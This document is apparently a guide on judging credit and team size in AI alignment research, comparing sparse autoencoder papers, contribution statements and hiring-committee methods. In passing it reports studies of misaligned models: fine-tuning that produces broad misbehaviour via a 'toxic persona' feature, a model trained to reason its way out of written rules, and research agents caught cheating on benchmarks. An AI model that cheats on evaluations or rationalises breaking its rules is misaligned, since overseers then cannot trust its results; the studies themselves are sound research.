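| *Toy Models of Superposition* | 2022 | 16 | Anthropic, Harvard | Theory and small experiments |
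| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 2022 | 5 | Redwood Research, Berkeley | Case study |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 51 | Anthropic | Training method |
| Conjecture's report | 2022 | 3 | Conjecture | Early experiments |
| *Language Models Can Explain Neurons* | 2023 | 10 | OpenAI | Automated analysis |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2023 | 5 | EleutherAI, MATS and other independent groups | Interpretability method |
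| Bricken and colleagues | 2023 | 24 | Anthropic | Interpretability method |
| *Emergent Misalignment* | 2025 | 8 | Truthful AI, universities and others | Experimental finding |

The first 12 works date from before 2025. The labs have since grown and might staff the same projects differently today.

Until 2020, the labs' papers in the table had six authors each, about the same as the one independent paper. From 2022 on, the median was 20 authors for the five lab works and five for the four independent ones. Some of the difference comes from the work itself, since InstructGPT and Constitutional AI involved training and testing large models. But *Toy Models of Superposition* used very small networks and still had 16 authors, so the labs may also be listing more of the people who helped.

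### Growth in AI author teams

Company teams have grown across AI research. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) analysed about 127,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 in the AI category of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They used a language model to sort the papers by the authors' employers. Many papers did not give clear affiliations, so the two researchers also calculated adjusted averages with those papers assigned to a group.

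| Authors' employers | 2021 | 2025 | 2021, adjusted | 2025, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 3.84 | 4.77 | 3.97 | 5.00 |
| Companies only | 4.63 | 7.73 | 4.48 | 6.95 |
| Both | 5.70 | 7.01 | 5.34 | 6.38 |

The adjusted average for company papers rose by 55%, compared with 26% for university papers. The paper's text gives 4.63 and 7.73 as the adjusted company averages, but its tables show that these are unadjusted.

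The adjustment is rough. About 37% of the 2025 papers had unknown affiliations, and the researchers checked only 50 such papers by hand for each year. In each sample, three to seven papers came only from companies.

A few very long author lists may also account for much of the growth. The published standard errors imply that the standard deviation of author counts on company papers rose from about 3 in 2021 to about 24 in 2025. Ten papers with 400 authors each would raise the 2025 average by 1.5 authors. Maganur and Kejriwal don't report medians, so we can't tell how much the typical company team grew. Their data also cover all kinds of AI research, not just alignment.

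### Two teams working on sparse autoencoders

In autumn 2023, a team of five and a team of 24 published papers within weeks of each other on the same basic method for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Single neurons are often unsuitable as these parts because they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

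*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that a network can represent more features (distinct patterns in its data) than it has neurons if it uses a combination of neurons for each feature and only a few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those features. It takes a list of numbers describing the model's activity, x, and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Training minimizes

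‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and c lists how active each feature is. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, and a higher α pushes the autoencoder to use fewer of them.

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture generated artificial data from features they had chosen and showed that an autoencoder could recover them. Their results on a small language model were less clear. They published the unfinished work so that others could build on it, and several independent researchers did. Four of those researchers, including Cunningham, wrote the 2023 paper with Sharkey.

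| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2023 | 4 October 2023 |
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Models studied | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which anyone can download | One-layer models that the team trained |
| Data for training an autoencoder | 5–50 million activity records | 8 billion activity records |
| Main part of the model studied | Residual stream, which carries information between layers | MLP layer, which contains the neurons |

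The smaller team needed little computing power. One training run took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics chip. To judge a feature, the team asked GPT-4 to describe it, then tested whether GPT-3.5 could predict from the description when the feature would be active. On average, the features scored higher than neurons and the results of older methods, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

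They also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They took a sentence in which Alice hands a snack to Bob and edited the model's features to make its predictions match those for a sentence about Vanessa instead. This took fewer edits than with principal component analysis, a standard way of breaking down data.

The method still lost information. Replacing the activity in one layer of Pythia-70M with the rebuilt version raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Results were mixed for MLP layers, where many features never became active.

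Bricken and colleagues made more progress on the MLP layer. They used far more data and reset features that had stopped responding, and their largest dictionary had 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Features matched better than neurons across two models trained from different random starting points, with a median correlation of 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The team also found that broad features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew, and they published an interactive site for browsing the features.

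The smaller team published first and used more realistic models, while the larger team examined a simpler model in much more depth. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the teams also had different resources and had been helping each other. Bricken commented on Conjecture's report, and Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, gave feedback on the smaller team's draft. The Anthropic paper thanks four of the smaller team's five authors for their comments and credits Conjecture with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

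The byline also exaggerates the difference in size, since Anthropic's paper names only five of its 24 authors as core contributors. (Its suggested citation adds a 25th author who is not in the byline.)

The history only partly fits the idea that small teams start new lines of research and large teams develop them. Three people at Conjecture ran the early tests and 24 at Anthropic scaled up the method, but a lab paper with 16 authors prompted the work.

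Bricken and colleagues expected later progress to depend on engineering that frontier labs do well. They calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But small teams kept contributing. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites two 2025 papers, one by four people on an improved autoencoder and one by three people on an alternative.

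The smaller team's paper also shows why a committee should check more than one version of a byline. The preprint lists Cunningham first and marks him, Ewart and Logan Riggs as equal contributors. The conference version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), has the same five authors but lists Robert Huben first. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites it under Huben's name, so a search for "Cunningham et al." could miss some citations.

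### Mentoring programmes and mixed teams

The smaller team was independent but had a lot of outside help. Cunningham took part in the mentoring programme MATS, which the paper says helped him greatly. OpenAI donated credits for the models that scored the features, and the cloud company CoreWeave gave computing power to EleutherAI, a nonprofit to which three of the authors belonged. Two authors had grants, and five OpenAI researchers discussed the experimental design.

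Mentoring programmes offer this kind of help to many small teams. Some MATS mentors work at frontier labs, and Anthropic's fellowship programme gives outside researchers funding, a mentor from the company and a computing budget. The resulting papers can have short bylines even though the work relied on a large organization.

Suppose two newcomers work full time for four months, and a mentor from a lab meets them for two hours a week. The mentor spends about 35 hours on the project, and the newcomers spend about 1,300 in total. If all three share credit equally, the lab gets a third of it, although the mentor worked less than 3% of the hours. But if the newcomers could not have found the question or paid for the computing without the lab, the lab's counterfactual contribution could be most of the paper. A funder that wants to support similar teams should therefore ask what the mentor and the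 lab provided, since paying two newcomers' salaries might not be enough.

Programmes may also affect research by training people labs later hire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites a 2025 Anthropic paper whose authors include Cunningham, Bricken and Templeton. Counting only papers written during a programme would miss this effect. But programmes choose promising applicants, some of whom would have succeeded anyway, so we can't tell from participants' later careers how much the mentoring helped.

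### Dividing papers between institutions

Papers with authors from several institutions make it harder to measure each institution's research output. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six US universities. They first counted each paper in full, then divided credit for it equally among its authors and gave each institution its own authors' shares.

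| Counting rule | Six universities | Five companies | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | 795 | 383 | 2.1 |
| Divided by authorship | 438 | 255 | 1.7 |

Dividing the papers cut the universities' total by 45% and the companies' by 33%. The universities probably lost more because a larger share of their coauthors worked at institutions outside the study.

Neither count includes most independent groups. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues would add nothing to either count, because none of its authors listed one of the 11 institutions. The divided count also ignores how many people at an institution worked on a paper. *Towards Monosemanticity* would count as one Anthropic paper whether it had 24 authors or five.

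One missing paper can also change an institution's citation total. Strauss and colleagues note that InstructGPT, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from their data. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research from 17,709 citations to about 30,700.

### Why a list of successes is weak evidence

The table of influential works leaves out the projects that failed. To compare team sizes, we need to know how many projects teams of each size attempted. The numbers below are invented to show how much this matters.

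| | Small teams | Large teams |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 1,000 | 200 |
| Authors per paper | 5 | 20 |
| Influential papers | 10 | 6 |
| Influential papers per 100 papers | 1 | 3 |
| Influential papers per 1,000 authors listed | 2 | 1.5 |

Small teams have more successes here, but a large-team paper is three times as likely to succeed. Small teams also have more successes per listed author. A funder with a fixed budget should care most about successes per dollar, counting the cost of computing as well as people.

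*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides an open collection of 1,780 AI safety papers up to July 2025, which could be a starting point for estimating the missing totals. But part of the collection came from 35 prominent labs and researchers, so it probably underrepresents lesser-known groups. It also can't include projects that ended without a paper.

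Access to models affects which teams can succeed. Strauss and colleagues point out that only AI companies can see records of how people use their products, reports of safety incidents and the data used to fine-tune their models. A three-person team without this access can't do some studies, however able its members are. *Emergent Misalignment* depended partly on OpenAI's decision to sell the public a service for training GPT-4o.

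Team size also depends on the kind of work. Theory needs fewer people than training a large model, so comparing *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Constitutional AI mostly compares two different tasks. The choice of influential works may also favour the labs, since a well-known name attracts readers. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, but that gap could reflect fame, topic or resources as well as quality.

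### Data for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would start with a list of projects made before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each project, researchers would need to record:

- everyone who worked on it and for how long, including mentors and engineers who were not authors
- the computing budget and the level of access to models
- the kind of work, and how far the idea had developed at the start
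- whether the team finished, abandoned or changed the project
- how useful the results were, according to experts who didn't know who produced them

Funders and mentoring programmes probably have some of this information in applications and final reports. The labs would have to share records of their own projects, including unpublished ones. With enough records, researchers could compare small and large teams that did the same kind of work with similar access.

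A mentoring programme with more good applicants than places could also run a randomized test by funding all the projects and choosing by lottery which ones get a lab mentor and extra computing power. If this support raised the chance of an influential result from 5% to 10%, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 430 projects in each group. A more common outcome would need fewer projects. If the share of projects whose work was reused by another team within two years rose from 30% to 45%, about 160 projects in each group would be enough.

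## Judging one researcher from a frontier-lab paper

Suppose a university is considering someone whose best-known work is a frontier lab's alignment paper with 20 authors. The university can't see the lab's internal records, and the lab's models, computers and staff may account for much of the result. It can still reach a useful judgement by taking these steps in order:

1. Read the contribution statement, the footnotes to the byline and the acknowledgements.
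2. Separate the idea, the execution, the infrastructure and the supervision, and note whose names appear under each.
3. Compare the person's work before and after the paper, and with other collaborators.
4. Examine their public code, talks and posts.
5. Ask referees what would have been missing or later without this person.
6. State a range for the person's contribution and a level of confidence in it.

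The committee contacts referees late in the process because the earlier steps help it ask better questions. Asking "Did she design the evaluation or only run it?" will get a more useful answer than asking for a general opinion. The committee will also have formed its own view of the work before it hears from a famous supervisor, whose reputation might otherwise decide the matter.

### A worked contribution statement

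*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) followed up the finding that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Its nine authors, all at OpenAI, showed that training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance has the same effect. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside the model that control the behaviour, including one they called the "toxic persona".

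A footnote marks six of the nine authors, the first five and the last, as core contributors. An appendix describes each person's work. The table groups these descriptions by role and lists people in byline order, which is not a ranking.

| Role | What the statement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Wang guided the overall vision and Mossing helped to guide it | Who first proposed the study |
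| Training data and models | Wang developed the main datasets, Wang and Watkins trained models, and Miserendino ran experiments on human-written data | How Wang and Watkins divided the training |
| Measuring misalignment | Wang designed the first evaluation and Watkins the core one | How much the second owed to the first |
| Finding the features | Dupré la Tour designed and implemented the method and identified the toxic persona feature | How much the method owed to earlier work that the paper cites |
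| Analysing the features | Makelov and Mossing each led work on how the features relate to different kinds of misalignment | Where one person's analysis ended and the other's began |
| Reinforcement learning | Chi introduced it to the project, ran the experiments and provided the first substantial evidence that it causes the problem | Whether a colleague would soon have tried it |
| Infrastructure | Miserendino debugged and improved the training setup | Who built GPT-4o and the systems it ran on |
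| Supervision | Heidecke and Patwardhan led teams and gave guidance, and Mossing managed the research team | How often they advised the others and what they changed |

The contribution statement gives far more information than the byline. Harmonic counting would give the fifth author 7% of the credit for the paper, but according to the statement, that author introduced a whole line of experiments. The last author managed the team and also led several analyses, so a committee that assumed the last author only supervised would miss part of the work.

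Some entries are still vague. "Guided the vision" could mean a weekly argument about what to test or a few comments at the start. The writing entry lists all nine authors.

Readers most easily overlook infrastructure work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) lists it under a separate heading. The Anthropic paper has 16 authors and introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words a model is poised to say, which can reveal reasoning that never appears in its answers. The first and last authors conceived the method. The fourth author helped write the first working version, made the calculations efficient and prepared the code for release. Two others trained the sparse autoencoders that several experiments needed. The acknowledgements also thank Anthropic's training and inference teams, whose support made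 it possible to study the company's production models.

### Comparing the person's other work

A paper's reference list is a convenient place to start. *Persona Features* cites a 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders that Dupré la Tour wrote with eight people, none of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper. The citation suggests that he brought relevant expertise to the project, but it doesn't show what he did on the earlier paper, so a committee would have to repeat the first two steps for that one.

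The committee should check whether the candidate has made the same kind of contribution with different colleagues. Suppose three papers credit the candidate with designing an evaluation. If the papers come from unrelated teams, the candidate is probably good at designing evaluations. If they all have the same supervisor, the supervisor may have supplied the designs.

Comparing a researcher's work over time is harder when they join or leave a frontier lab, because their resources change too. Someone who wrote three large studies at a lab and one small one after moving to a university may still choose good questions but have lost access to the models. Someone who joins a lab may seem to improve suddenly because they gained that access. The questions they asked and how well they tested their answers are a better basis for comparison than the scale of their experiments.

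### Public code, talks and posts

A dated post that proposes an experiment months before the paper is good evidence of who had the idea, though the author may have been writing up a group discussion. A recorded talk can also help, especially if the speaker takes questions, because people who made the main decisions can usually explain which alternatives they tried and why those failed.

Public code used to be some of the best evidence of who had done the technical work, but the amount of code is now a much weaker sign because AI systems write so much of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

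If both figures apply to an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and wrote nearly all of them herself, she now merges 800, of which fewer than 160 are her own. Her total has risen by 700%, but the number of lines she writes herself has risen by less than 60% and may well have fallen.

Anthropic made these measurements of its own product, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The 80% covers lines merged into production. It is probably an underestimate for research, since the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The company also warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

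The change extends beyond Anthropic. GitHub recorded about one billion commits in all of 2025, but 275 million a week by mid-2026. A candidate's 2,000 commits in 2026 therefore can't be compared with someone else's 2,000 in 2023.

A candidate who directs an AI system may still have done the hard part, which is deciding what to build and noticing when the result is wrong. A committee can look for evidence of this in the tests the candidate added, the changes they rejected and their comments on other people's code. It can also pick one important change and ask the candidate why they made it, how they knew it worked and what the AI system got wrong.

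Running experiments is also becoming weaker evidence of a researcher's ability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code and tested the results. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

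The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The study is still a reason to ask more about a candidate whose main contribution was raising a score on an existing benchmark. Building the benchmark, or noticing that a high score came from cheating, would be harder to replace. (The researchers caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs.)

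Anthropic likewise says that people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends, but AI systems now make suggestions about these things too. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models what to do next. A separate model rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model in April 2026 as better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Good judgement is still valuable, but a good decision in the record may not have been the candidate's own, so the committee should ask how the candidate reached it.

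### What to ask referees

A referee's most useful contribution is an account of what would have happened without the candidate. "If she had left in the second month, what would the paper have looked like?" is a good way to ask, because it is hard to answer with praise alone. The answers have quite different implications:

- If the team would have dropped a whole set of experiments, the candidate was essential to that part of the paper.
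- If a colleague would have taken over after a month, the candidate did necessary work that someone else could also do.
- If another group was about to publish the same result, even the whole team may have made little difference to when the field learned it.

A reader can also check the last possibility against the literature. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper from another group, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, on a closely related subject, so someone might have found similar features without them, though probably not in the same models.

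At least one referee should have worked beside the candidate instead of managing them, because a supervisor may not know who spent three weeks repairing the training code. Former colleagues who have left the lab may speak more freely, but they can also hold grudges. The committee should question the referees separately and ask each about another author of the paper too. If a referee credits both people with the same idea, the committee will at least know to ask again.

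### Why one number misleads

On a 20-author paper, the first author's share is 5% under equal counting and about 28% under harmonic counting. Both figures are the same whether the paper could not have existed without that person or a colleague could have taken over with a two-week delay.

A committee should therefore report the person's credit share and their counterfactual contribution separately, each as a range. Take Nadia, an invented candidate who is seventh of 20 authors. The formulas would give her 4% or 5%. After reading the statement and speaking to referees, the committee decides that the evaluation accounts for 30–40% of the paper's value, that Nadia did 60–80% of the work on it, and that she did little else. Her share is between 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% and 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. The inputs are judgements, so the committee rounds outward and writes:

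- **Credit share:** 15–35%, with moderate confidence. The statement and two referees agree about what she did, but the value of the evaluation is a matter of opinion.
- **Counterfactual contribution:** the evaluation would have come two to six months later without her, with low confidence. Only one referee was able to judge this.

Confidence in an estimate should depend on how many independent sources agree. A simple check is for two committee members to make their estimates before discussing them. If one says 5–10% and the other says 25–40%, both should have low confidence, however sure each feels.

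### What is different about frontier labs

Part of a lab paper's value comes from access that no outside researcher has, however talented. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their sparse autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's original training data and experimented on versions of OpenAI's models without safety training.

Testing a method outside the lab is one way to separate the researchers' idea from their access to the lab's resources. Gurnee and colleagues released code for the Jacobian lens, and an interactive version runs on models that anyone can download. Their standard lens used 1,000 short passages of text, but it did better than two older methods with as few as ten passages. If outside groups get useful results from the lens on small models, its inventors deserve credit for something that did not depend on Anthropic's resources. If it works only on the largest private models, it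 will be much harder to tell how much credit belongs to them rather than to those resources.

Labs may also be able to replace people more easily. A university group that loses its only interpretability researcher may have to stop, while a lab with 30 of them can reassign one, so a person's absence might delay a lab paper by only a few weeks. But if the replacement leaves her own project for three months, most of the delay falls on that project, and a committee that looks at one paper won't see it. Even a large lab may find some people hard to replace, because its private code may take months to learn.

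Much of what people do at labs never becomes a paper. A researcher might spend a year testing a model before release or developing a method that the company decides to keep secret. The committee should not assume that a candidate did little work during a gap in their publications, but it can't give credit for work it knows nothing about. Before the interview, it can ask the candidate what their confidentiality agreement allows them to discuss. Many people will be able to describe the size of the team, the decisions they made and how they dealt with a failure without revealing the method. A former manager may be able to confirm the candidate's level of responsibility. If neither can say enough, the committee could give every candidate the same short paid task on a public model, which would provide evidence that isn't confidential.

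Individual researchers are especially hard to judge from reports on new AI models, which often list people without their individual roles. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a model report with Honglin Guo and Tao Gui as project leads, names 34 core contributors in alphabetical order, followed by other contributors. Core status suggests a larger contribution, but one core contributor might have designed the training method while another collected data.

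*Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, groups people by area, which is more useful, although seven of the 14 people under model architecture and training are also among the 14 under data. *Olmo 3* also describes contributions as "fluid" across team boundaries. Within each area, the names are in alphabetical order by first name, so a committee that checks only surnames might mistake the order for a ranking. For reports like these, the first two steps produce very little, and the committee has to rely on referees and the person's other work.

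### The same steps for an independent researcher

Roles are often clearer in a small group. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model to follow a set of written rules, then rewarded it for breaking them, and it learned to break them despite the earlier training. In one experiment, 92% of its harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the same model without the earlier training.

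According to the contribution statement, the first author designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, the second managed the project and gave feedback, and the third supervised. A committee learns more about the first author from this than it would from most lab statements, but it leaves out who proposed the question. AI assistants wrote code, ran and monitored experiments, and drafted parts of the text, according to a separate note. The committee would therefore ask the first author the same questions about AI use that it would ask someone from a lab.

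The third step is less conclusive. The first author's earlier 2026 paper, on training models to be helpful without safety limits, also has Roger as a coauthor, though the remaining author is different. The committee can't separate the researcher's contribution from the supervisor's using two papers they both worked on, so it would need a paper without Roger or a detailed account from him.

The team had smaller but not negligible resources. The first two authors belonged to MATS and Roger works at Anthropic, and both organizations supported the project. The team used a single model with 20 billion parameters and trained it only once on each version of the rules. These limits are a good reason to be cautious about the findings, but they shouldn't count much against the researcher, who may not have been able to afford more. The committee could ask what the first author would have done with ten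 times the computing power, and look for an answer that includes the experiment most likely to prove the paper wrong.

The counterfactual is also different here, because with only three authors and one of them running the experiments, the paper might well have stopped if that person had left. But MATS might have paired the supervisor with another newcomer, who could have done something equally useful. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Colognese and Ward, who had found similar self-justifying reasoning in models trained not to cheat, so part of the result would have been known without this paper, even if the first author was indispensable to it.

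Credit for work done outside the labs can still be hard to divide. The contribution statement in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) credits three people jointly with leading the project, doing the vast majority of the experiments and leading the writing, so a committee considering only one of them can't use it to identify that person's share. The computing power came from Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, so independent teams are not always short of computing resources.

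*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has a contribution statement that is easier to use because it lists conceiving the project separately from building the agents and drafting the paper. Its first paragraph says that two core team members conceived the project, but further down it adds that two outside collaborators also contributed to the conception. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would give the two core team members too much credit.

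### Common errors

A committee can check a draft assessment for these signs before relying on it.

| Error | Sign in the assessment |
|---|---|
| Treating byline position as a measure of work | The conclusion would change if the same names appeared in another order |
| Giving one person credit for a shared task | It says "she trained the models" when the statement names two people |
| Crediting the person with the lab's resources | The praise is mostly about the size of the model or the experiment |
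| Using code volume as evidence | It cites lines or commits but describes no decision the person made |
| Confusing a credit share with indispensability | It uses a percentage to answer what would have happened without the person |
| Counting one opinion several times | Every favourable point comes from the same supervisor |
| Treating confidential work as no work | It describes a year without papers as an inactive year |
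| Penalizing an independent researcher for a small budget | The main criticism is that the experiments were small |
| Claiming too much precision | It gives a single figure, or a range with no reasons for its limits |
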